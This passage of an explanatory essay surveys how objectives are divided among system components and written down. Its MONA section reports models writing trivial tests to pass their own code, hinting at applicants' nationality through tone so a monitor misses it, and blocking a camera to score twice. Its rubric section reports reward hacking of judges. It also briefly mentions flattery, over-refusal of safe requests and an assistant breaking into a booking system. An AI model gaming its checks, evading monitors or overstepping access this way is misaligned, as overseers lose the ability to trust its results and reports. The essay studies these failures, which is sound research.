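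Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks. Routers usually send data along the path with the least delay for their own traffic, without accounting for the delays this causes to other traffic. The delay per packet was up to 32% higher with this method than when routers learned from an approximate difference reward, even though the routers using the usual method had better information about delays.

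When drivers each choose their own best route, adding a road can even make every trip more costly, which is known as Braess' paradox. In one example, six drivers split evenly between two roads, and each trip costs 83. Then a low-cost shortcut opens between the roads. Each driver takes the route that costs them least, and once nobody can gain by switching, every trip costs 92.

It might seem enough to make the local rewards add up to the total. In a simulation by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, this failed badly. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth *x* exp(−*x*/6), which is highest with six visitors and close to zero in a large crowd. The researchers compared three rewards, with these results in a typical run after 2,000 weeks:

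| Each agent's reward | Total value of the week |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The total value of the week | 6.01 |
| Its difference reward | 13.05 |

Agents that received equal shares kept moving to the emptiest nights until about 24 of them came every night, which is far too many. Rewarding every agent with the whole total aligns their objectives with the system's, but one agent's choice is hard to detect in a total that also depends on 167 others. Agents rewarded this way needed 6,500 weeks to reach the best total, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards.

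As Wolpert and colleagues point out, the alignment that difference rewards provide covers only changes by one agent at a time. Suppose two notifications are useful only together, such as a link and the code that opens it, so that one alone is worth −1 to the user and both are worth 5. If neither module is sending, each would get −1 for sending alone, so neither starts. The company also has to know what the value would have been without a message. In the bar example, a formula gives that value, but a real app would have to estimate it, perhaps by withholding some messages at random.

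### Learning local objectives from the final result

No formula shows how much a search query contributed to the answer that a chain of language models eventually gives. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, estimate this by experiment. Their method, Optimas, trains a local reward for each component of a compound system as follows:

1. Run the system up to the component, and have the component produce two different outputs.
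2. Run the rest of the system several times from each output, and average the final scores.
3. Record which output led to the higher average.
4. Train a model on many such pairs to give the better output a higher local reward.

If one search query leads to final scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and another to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the first ranks higher, with an average of 0.7 against 0.5. Optimas then adjusts the component to raise its local reward by rewording its instructions, training it further or choosing a different model. It keeps the change only if the whole system also scores better on a small set of test cases. Changing one component alters how the other components' outputs affect the final score, so Optimas keeps updating the local rewards with new comparisons.

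Wu and colleagues tested the method on five systems. The table shows scores out of 100, each on its task's own measure.

| Task | Before tuning | Best competing method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shopper's next product | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical research questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Answering questions that need several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
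| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas reports an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative. The gain is about 10.6% if the comparison is always with the highest other score, including the score before tuning. The local rewards picked the output with the better final result 78% of the time, while a language model given 20 examples to judge from did no better than chance. The method has the same limit as difference rewards, since the theory guarantees only that it reaches a point where changing any one component alone cannot improve the result.

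*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the components without local rewards. It considers requests such as one for three pictures of a cat getting angrier. A language model writes three captions, and an image model draws a picture for each. In one attempt, the captions went from calm to slightly irritated to very angry and the image model followed them, but the pictures together showed no clear progression. Each model had done its own task, so the fault was visible only in the final result.

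Their method, SysDPO, uses preferences between final results. The probability that the system produces a particular set of captions and pictures is a product:

*p*(captions and pictures) = *p*(captions, given the request) × *p*(pictures, given the captions)

Training makes the preferred set more likely relative to the rejected one. If the language model becomes twice as likely to write the preferred captions, and the image model 1.5 times as likely to draw the preferred pictures from them, the whole set becomes three times as likely. Because the two factors multiply, each model can be trained through its own. A single comparison pushes both models towards the preferred set, so it takes many varied comparisons to tell which model was responsible for the difference. If nobody recorded the intermediate outputs, a second version of the method fills them in with a few likely ones.

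| Models trained | Picture sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32% |
| Image model only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both together | 73% |

Wang and colleagues also tested a pair of small language models, in which one drafts an answer and the other revises it. The pair's answers beat a good reference answer 12.8% of the time before training, 16.6% after each model had trained separately, and 19.8% after joint training. Even in a two-model system, a model that does well by itself may still work poorly with the other.

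### Aligned with the wrong total

Both methods align components with a final score that somebody else has chosen, and that score may be wrong. Suppose the language-learning company uses difference rewards but measures the total value of an evening by opens. One message brings 0.5 opens and two bring 0.8, so the second sender's difference reward is +0.3. Both modules therefore send, which aligns perfectly with the company's measure, but the user is back to 4.

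The experiments contain similar cases. For questions that need several documents, Wu and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Curie" scores 1, while "It was Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes" scores about 0.36. The local reward for the component that writes the answers came to score short outputs higher, and Optimas rewrote the component's instructions to limit the length of its answers. Short answers suit a user who wants only a name, but someone who wants to learn about the subject may prefer the longer one.

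In the picture experiment, the preferences came from a formula. Software rated each picture for a quality such as brightness, and the formula rewarded sequences in which that rating rose in even steps, so three pictures of unrelated rooms could score as well as three of the same room. In the bar simulation, the total is highest when six agents come on each of six nights and the other 132 crowd into the seventh. This outcome looks odd from the visitors' side because the total does not count how many of them have a bad evening.

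When a system's overall objective poorly reflects what its users care about, aligning the modules' objectives more closely with it can make the system worse for those users. Choosing the overall objective is a separate task that no method of dividing it among modules can replace.

### Judging the steps instead of the result

If the final measure is unreliable, one response is to stop training on it. Process supervision judges the steps by which a system reaches a result, whereas outcome supervision judges the result. The case for it appears in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published in 2022. The argument runs as follows:

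1. In the short term, process supervision makes AI more useful for tasks whose outcomes people cannot observe in time, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research.
2. In the long term, it avoids the catastrophes that could follow when capable systems game the measures of their outcomes.
3. Both approaches tend to become entrenched, outcome supervision much more so.
4. It is still open which approach the most powerful systems will use.
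5. Therefore, it is crucial to develop process supervision now.

Ought uses a search engine to illustrate the choice between systems based on outcomes and systems based on process. An outcome-based engine learns whatever ranking leads users to give high ratings. For a process-based engine, designers start from a description of how to evaluate a result well. They break a question such as "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and train a separate model to answer each. A mixed design keeps these models but learns from user ratings how much weight to give each answer.

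The first premise is plausible when people know what good steps look like. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it launched because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. But many tasks are hard to divide into steps that make sense on their own, and Ought calls this the fundamental problem to solve. A commenter on the post worried that people do not yet have the right processes to teach, and that fixed processes could limit what a model comes up with.

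The experiments with o3 support the second premise's claim that systems learn to game outcome measures. They do not show that judging steps is safe. Process supervision removes the reward for a result that looks good, but a supervisor's approval of a step is also a proxy. A model could learn to write steps that look careful, as chatbots learned to write replies that please people.

Another objection in the comments is that complicated modular systems may not be easier for people to understand. The commenter argued that if a learned system was trained for a known outcome in a known environment, its failures may be easier to predict than those of thousands of lines of code that perform equally well. People might then do better to put their limited attention into specifying the outcome. The British liver score partly supports this, since the error about cancer patients was hard to see even though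 the score's parts were readable. But knowing what outcome o3 was trained for did not let researchers predict whether it would keep a promise. People have to test either kind of system on actual cases, and with modules they can test the parts as well as the whole.

### The pressure to train end to end

In the comments on Ought's post, Ivan Vendrov objected mainly to the third premise. Ought imagined that a process-based system could protect its own structure. One part would propose a change that improved the overall score, and another would reject it because it blurred the components' roles. Vendrov asked why the people who maintain such a system would include this check despite strong pressure to improve the score.

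End-to-end training creates pressure against dividing a system into modules, because it adjusts all components together to improve one final measure. Ought concedes that this can almost always produce a better result on any single measure. But components may stop doing what their names suggest. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the game. Training fits all its components together to maximise reward, so this one need not represent the game in a way people can interpret.

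The search engine is an example of how a module can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Suppose it scores pages by averaging the scores from two modules, relevance and trustworthiness. A careful medical page gets 6 for relevance and 9 for trustworthiness, and a sensational page gets 8 and 3. Users rate the sensational page higher.

| | Medical page | Sensational page |
|---|---|---|
| Original modules, equal weights | 7.5 | 5.5 |
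| End-to-end training raises the sensational page's trustworthiness to 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Original modules, 80% of the weight on relevance | 6.6 | 7 |

End-to-end training can match the users' ratings by changing the trustworthiness module's scores. An engineer who inspects the module later will then find a score of 8 for a page that no expert would trust. The mixed design produces the same ranking by changing only the weights. Its users are no better off, but the page's trustworthiness score is still 3, and anyone can see that the engine now gives trustworthiness little weight and argue for changing it back.

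Much of the evidence confirms the pressure to train systems end to end. Ought notes that end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. In the experiment with two language models, joint training outperformed separate training. Local-global alignment does not keep a module to its intended role. Optimas gives components separate rewards but learns those rewards from the final score, so a component called "trustworthiness" could earn a high reward for anything that raised user ratings.

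Vendrov suggested another reason companies might choose modules. A company building a robot arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or combine a general vision network with a general movement network. The general networks would probably be cheaper, because the cost of training them could be spread across many products. The savings Gravara and colleagues measured fit this prediction. Another commenter added that maintainers have their own reason to care about process, because a system optimised only for its score may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

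Since 2022, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps, while companies have continued to combine finished models with search tools, calculators and filters. A typical product is therefore made of modules, the largest of which was trained on outcomes, so neither side of Ought's fourth premise has won outright. Companies keep building products this way because the parts are cheap and reusable, but this does not make the largest module easier to understand internally.

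### Rewarding foresight instead of later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply process supervision within the training of a single model. They are concerned with strategies that take several steps, where an early step earns nothing improper by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

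ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) replaces the later rewards with a judgement made in advance:

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of how useful the action looks for the future

Training optimises only for the short term, but the overseer's approval takes long-term effects into account. A model can therefore still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer beforehand. The overseer does not have to recognise a bad strategy, because training no longer rewards the model for setting one up.

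In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets one reward if the tests are correct and another for the share of them that its code passes, but nobody checks whether the tests are thorough. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 1 point for correctness, and the code passes 70% of the thorough tests or all the easy ones. The model then gets a higher total reward for writing easy tests.

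| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA favours neither kind. In the experiment, the ordinarily trained model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so they were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model received the same feedback and had a lower measured reward, but it wrote better programs.

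In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about identical finances when the applicant was English. The monitor almost never penalised this. When the model was trained with MONA instead, nationality did not affect its decisions.

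The last experiment uses a small grid world in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so a program that first blocks the camera can score twice. Using the original data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA training, it never did so and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

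All three settings are simple, and the researchers designed them to bring out this kind of cheating. They show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would matter in practice. MONA also has several costs and gaps:

- It usually earns less measured reward. Where the measure is good, this is a real loss. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.
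- It does nothing about cheating in a single step. The model that writes its own tests could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter.
- It leaves a reward for making an action look good to the overseer.
- It depends on overseers who can judge each step. Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned approver and still saw no cheating, but in the best run the program did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run was very short, with 1,536 training steps where the original had about a million, so the program may simply not have trained for long enough.

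The approval also must not depend on what actually happens. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again, because hints led to decisions that scored well.

This result exposes a conflict between MONA and Optimas. Optimas calculates a component's reward by running the rest of the system and using the final score, which is close to the kind of approval that brought the cheating back. It would probably also teach a loan-application rewriter to hint at nationality. Tying each step's reward to the final score improves the result if that score is trustworthy. Otherwise, it is safer to reward steps without using the final score, but someone then has to judge them well.

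Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can still detect and correct most cheating, and they advise more monitoring first. They make an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They argue for preparing now because monitoring will stop being enough once systems find strategies that people cannot follow.

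### Which parts of the gap modules can close

Modules help most when a system departs from its specification. A team can test a stop-sign detector on tilted and half-hidden signs more thoroughly than it can test everything a car does, and can replace the detector if it fails. Written rules can also limit the damage from a learned component, if the rules do not use that component's output as their input.

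Dividing a system into modules helps less when the specification misses what people want. If a part's purpose is clear by itself, engineers can correct its objective without changing the rest, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they changed only what the hospital software predicted. But some things that users care about belong to no single part. Neither notification module is responsible for giving the user a quiet evening, so even a perfect specification of each could leave that out. Some failures also arise only in combination, as when changes to ChatGPT each passed their own tests but together made it flatter its users. A divided system therefore still needs to be tested as a whole, against a measure of what its users want.

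Dividing a system into modules does not resolve a conflict between the operator's interests and the user's. If the language-learning company earns money from every open, it can build two excellent modules and set them both to send. A separate, readable weight on opens would at least let users or a regulator see that choice and object to it. That would be much harder if one network had learned the whole policy end to end.

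## Writing down the objective: ends, constraints, weights and rubrics

Before engineers can give each module an objective, somebody has to decide what the whole system is for. Designers first find the ends that matter to people, separate these from the means of reaching them, and choose a measure for each end. They then set limits that no result may cross, decide how to trade off everything else, and test the objective on cases where its measures conflict.

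Many of the failures described so far come from a mistake in one of these steps. Boston's planners left out an end, the British liver score counted no years of life beyond the fifth, and Facebook treated comments, which can be a means to friendly contact, as the contact itself.

### Ends and means

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which they want because they lead to something else. Asking why an objective matters leads from means to ends. In the reading app, clicks matter because nobody can enjoy an article without opening it. Most readers will have no further reason for wanting to enjoy their articles, so for them enjoyment is an end.

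If only people who clicked on an article can call it worth reading, the endorsement rate already reflects the benefit of getting them to click. Rewarding clicks separately for the reader's sake would count that benefit twice. Including clicks in the formula therefore mostly serves the company, and the weight it gives them determines how much reader satisfaction it will give up for more clicks.

### How investigators' goals became requirements

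Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with what a system has to do. One of its methods, KAOS, starts from goals. Analysts break each goal into subgoals that together achieve it, or into alternatives that would each achieve it, until every remaining goal can be assigned to a single person or component. Goals assigned to the software become requirements, and those assigned to people or other parts of its surroundings become assumptions.

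Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, used KAOS to design a system that helps a British law enforcement agency identify suspects in online child sexual abuse. They drew 557 distinct goals from interviews with eleven investigators, classed 203 of these as assumptions and selected 30 as software requirements for a prototype. They assigned 15 of the 30 to learned models and 13 to ordinary software, and left the other two to investigators.

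Investigators used phrases such as "high harm" in different ways, so the team could not turn them directly into requirements. Psychologists and linguists labelled passages in chat logs and forum posts, and the team then matched the concepts in the goals to those labels. If a concept had no label, the team added one, asked for more data or changed the goal. Only 106 of the 636 behavioural labels matched anything in the goals, so much of the early labelling covered things the prototype did not need.

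The team also had to weigh recall, the share of relevant passages that a model finds, against precision, the share of flagged passages that are relevant. It put recall first because missing a suspect is worse than reading an irrelevant message. For one feature with only 72 labelled examples, a neural network and a program that learns logical rules both had a recall of 1.00, but the network's precision was 0.62 and the rule learner's was 0.83. In a batch with 20 relevant passages, both would find all 20, but the network would flag about 32 passages in total and the rule learner about 24.

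Writing down assumptions shows where a design depends on people. The prototype's predictions are only advice, and the design assumes an investigator checks each one before acting. If a tired investigator approved the list without reading it, the system could harm an innocent person while meeting every software requirement. Alrajeh and colleagues tested the models' accuracy, which does not show whether investigators using them find suspects sooner.

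### A small reward for a means can ruin the result

Objectives often include means because means are easier to observe than ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a small example to show how much harm this can do.

A system moves between three states: an ordinary state, a means and an end. Each step in the ordinary state is worth 0. A step at the means is worth −1, because the work takes effort, and a step at the end is worth a large amount, say 100. An attempt to move from the ordinary state to the means rarely succeeds, say once in 100 tries. Once at the means, the system can stay there or go on to the end, and from the end it returns to the ordinary state.

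The best policy is always to move on. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the objective gives 5 points for each step at the means, a twentieth of the value of the end.

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step under the altered objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

A system that maximises the altered objective stays at the means forever, which earns the lowest possible true reward. Any reward above about 1 point per step would have the same effect, because the system can reach the end only once every 102 steps.

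The theorem treats such an objective as a mixture. Let *r* be the true reward of a state, and let *V* be its value, which is how much reward above the long-run average the best policy collects from that state onwards. A proxy conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)*r* + β*V*

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to reach, every policy that maximises the proxy will stay at the means. With the numbers above, a β of 3% is enough for this to happen.

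Systems that learn from people's choices can easily pick up such a mixture. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables, even though she would rather have a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards makes this mistake, learning *V* instead of *r*, if people compare single steps by considering where each one leads.

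Marklund and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program with a learned reward played the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients first practise resisting a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually for longer. If the objective rewards each short success, and cured patients leave, the therapist scores highest by keeping patients on the first exercise.

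The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems where a system can rarely reach its goal but can linger at a stage that is valuable only for what it leads to. A route planner that gives a little credit for staying on main roads probably avoids this problem, because the trip still has to finish.

Developers also have a good reason to reward means, because systems learn faster when they get credit along the way. A method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 allows this without changing which policy is best. It gives points for progress and takes them back when the system loses that progress or moves on. In the example, the system would gain 5 points on reaching the means and lose them on leaving, so staying there would earn nothing extra.

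### Limits and weights

Once designers have measures for the ends, they can combine them with weights. Suppose the reading app gives weight *w* to an article's click rate and 1 − *w* to its endorsement rate:

score of A = 0.30*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.05 + 0.25*w*

score of B = 0.10*w* + 0.09(1 − *w*) = 0.09 + 0.01*w*

Article A wins once *w* exceeds 1/6. This threshold is easier to judge as an exchange rate. Per 1,000 showings, A brings 200 more clicks than B and 40 fewer endorsements, so it wins if an endorsement is worth fewer than five clicks in the formula.

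The company could instead require an endorsement rate of at least 6% and then rank by clicks. A fails with 5%, so B gets the slot, and nobody has to say how many clicks an endorsement is worth.

Limits and weights differ most when a system searches for extremes. Suppose article C gets 600 clicks and 40 endorsements per 1,000 showings. With *w* at 0.1, an endorsement counts as much as nine clicks, and C scores 0.096, higher than B (0.091) and A (0.075), although it satisfies the fewest readers. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another, and a system choosing from millions of articles will find the ones where this happens. The 6% limit excludes C however many clicks it gets.

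A limit is therefore better when no amount of one thing should compensate for too little of another, or when nobody can defend an exchange rate. It has weaknesses of its own:

- It gives no credit for doing better than required. An article with 120 clicks and 60 endorsements would beat B, gaining 20 clicks at the cost of 30 satisfied readers.
- It treats nearly identical cases very differently. The bank's limit of 5,000 euros blocked a hotel bill of 5,200 euros and would have passed one of 4,900.
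- It is sensitive to chance. An article with a true endorsement rate of 5% will reach 6% about one time in twelve over 1,000 showings. An app that tests hundreds of gripping articles will let some through by luck.
- Sometimes nothing meets it, and somebody has to decide whether to leave the slot empty or relax the rule.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by setting a limit for anything that must not be traded away, and using weights only to choose among the options that meet those limits.

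### Classifiers for one value at a time

A formula can include a value such as honesty or variety only if the system has some way to recognise it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe how the operators of large recommenders have given their systems this ability. Staff notice a problem, such as clickbait, define it, collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. They then adjust the recommender to show more or less of what the classifier finds by changing its training objective, changing its ranking, or favouring updates that improve a measure based on the classifier.

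Platforms first fought clickbait with simple measures, such as how long readers stayed on a page before coming back. Classifiers trained on human labels worked better, which Stray and colleagues attribute to more human feedback and a more flexible model. Platforms have also used this approach to promote what they want more of. Spotify, for example, defined a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity.

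The main weakness is that staff deal with one value at a time, often after the harm has spread. A platform that optimises for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make its service more addictive. Each new value can take months or years of work, and staff tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. Classifiers for abusive language have also misclassified posts in ways biased by race and gender. Publishers who learn what a classifier penalises can write to avoid the penalty, much as authors on X adapted to the weight on replies.

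Stray and colleagues propose involving, from the start, the people a system affects. They cite a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities. Each model's output then counted as a vote on how the service should make its decisions. The project's researchers reported that this method distributed food better and that people considered it fairer.

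### Weights from the public

Kidney exchanges let patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors, either two at a time or in longer cycles. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but several sets often tie. For example, if one patient could swap with either of two others, the choice depends on accidental details of the program. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public how to break such ties.

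They first asked 100 people which facts about patients should count and which should not. From the answers they chose age, drinking habits before diagnosis and general health. They gave each fact two possible values, which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then compared every pair of profiles. To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used a model in which the chance of choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is

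*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

If a program used these scores as plain weights and maximised the total, it would save one healthy young patient instead of four young patients in remission, whose scores add up to 0.94. But participants had only said whom they preferred when one kidney was available, and nobody had asked them to compare one life with four. Freedman and colleagues therefore made the number of transplants a constraint. Their program first finds the largest possible number, then uses the scores only to choose among the solutions that reach it.

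In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores, but the scores strongly affected which patients did. Those with the most favoured profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. The exact scores hardly mattered, since replacing them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order produced almost the same matches.

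Freedman and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not recommend using their weights. A real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons. The simulations also leave out the incentive patients would have to understate their drinking.

People's answers may not be stable enough to base an objective on either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 people the same kidney cases several times over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some came to consider fewer facts over time, while others seemed to change their answers at random. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which some people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count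 after the interviewer asked for their reasons.

A change of mind after reflection may deserve more weight than the first answer, but a change caused by tiredness does not. Choices alone do not show the reason for a change, so it would help to repeat the questions on another day and ask people for their reasons. Using the answers only to break ties also limits the effect of mistaken answers, because errors that leave the order of the profiles unchanged matter little.

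### Rules as rewards

Companies that train chatbots can write down what a good reply contains and have another model check for it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried this for requests that may be unsafe. Human raters had filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. For example, some preferred replies that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

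The researchers broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of a reply. The total reward adds these to the score from an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model's score + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

The researchers generated examples of ideal, flawed and unacceptable replies, then used a program to fit the weights so that better replies got higher totals. The fitting took a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions.

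Human evaluators then compared three models. The last column is the F1 score, a type of average that is low if either of the other two figures is low.

| Training | Replies free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but F1 weights an unsafe reply and a needless refusal equally. If the company had set a limit of no unsafe replies, the model trained on human ratings would have won. The ranking therefore depends on whether the company uses weights or limits, which the experiment could not settle.

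Mu and colleagues found that their method depends on the grader, though they do not report that the chatbot learned to exploit the rules. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Small graders mostly taught the chatbot to refuse. Similarly, the first model trained on human data refused every safe request in the test, because too few of the comparisons showed refusal as the worse reply.

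The method suits behaviour that people can describe in simple statements. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay, where they suggest combining a few rules with human preferences.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria written for a particular question. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the person to call an ambulance. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually working from a good reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge, also a language model, then scored the answers.

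In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. In another, which worked best, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall rating. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test than a model trained on ratings without a rubric. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse, because they missed what each question required.

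Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights potentially brittle. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, mentioning the ambulance, along with two important ones and three optional ones, for a total weight of 3.3. An answer that omits the ambulance but meets every other criterion scores 70%, higher than the 61% for an answer that mentions it and meets one important and one optional criterion. FrontierCode avoids this by giving a zero for failing an essential criterion, which turns that criterion into a limit.

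HealthBench itself consists of rubrics written by doctors, so the 31% gain partly shows that training on rubrics raises scores on rubrics. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice test is better evidence of general improvement.

Researchers at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, later studied how models exploit such rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

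One study measured judges' errors by calculating what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied during training were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges. With a weak, cheap judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medical questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or only mentioned the general topic.

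Training with a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger judges to compare a medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised the completeness of the model's answers by about 1 point but lowered their accuracy by 0.9 and their concision by 2.9.

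Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' contents caused this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should include, but cannot list every way of being wrong, long-winded or irrelevant, so the model can raise its score by adding more. Their evidence is a correlation, and the judges without a rubric are language models too. Still, the same judges reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, which is hard to explain unless the rubric omits something that affects their judgement.

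To make rubrics harder to exploit, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly remove 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick which satisfies one criterion is not always rewarded. They measured quality with a stronger judge not used in training. Without the method, quality on science questions peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, even though the training judge's scores kept rising. The same pattern appears when a reward model is overoptimised. With criteria removed at random, quality still fell, but only to about 53%.

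Random removal cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses this by repairing defects in rubrics before training starts. Both approaches still require comparing the trained model's answers with its earlier ones without using the rubric, because a rubric-based test may have the same omissions.

### Can users say what they want?

All these methods depend on somebody putting goals into words, and many users cannot. Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI*, report a panel discussion in which requirements experts made this point. For example, a chatbot's travel plan may leave out the travel time between stops, and the traveller may notice only during the trip.

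A common reply is that people recognise good results even if they cannot describe them. *Learning What to Optimize*, a keynote abstract published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, presents methods based on this idea. A university planner may be unable to define a fair exam timetable but can choose between two, and software can infer the planner's priorities from a series of such choices. In a newer version, the planner describes the goals in ordinary language and a language model makes the comparisons. Applications include exam timetables at Cornell University and logistics for the US Marines.

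Recognition works well when the fault is visible in the result, as in Boston's new school timetable, but badly when the fault appears later or somewhere else. The traveller approves the plan before the trip can reveal its faults, and the diner approves the reservation without seeing that the assistant broke into the booking system to get it. Choices also mix means with ends, as Alice's choice of vegetables did. Users' comparisons are therefore a good way to learn how they trade off things they can see, but accuracy, legality and harm to others need written limits from people who can check them.

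Asking the reading app's editor to choose between two articles reveals nothing about the weights if one beats the other on both clicks and endorsement. Choosing B over A shows that the editor values an endorsement at more than five clicks. Choosing B over C, which has 500 more clicks and 50 fewer endorsements than B, shows that the editor values an endorsement at more than ten. If the editor still chooses B however many clicks its rival gets, no exchange rate will describe that preference, and the app should use a limit instead of a weight.

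## Leaving the objective uncertain, or optimising less

People who write an objective can include only what they have thought of and found a way to measure. An editor who keeps choosing between articles reveals how many clicks an endorsement is worth, but not how much accuracy matters if no measure of it is on the screen. This limit is the basis of an argument against relying on any fixed objective:

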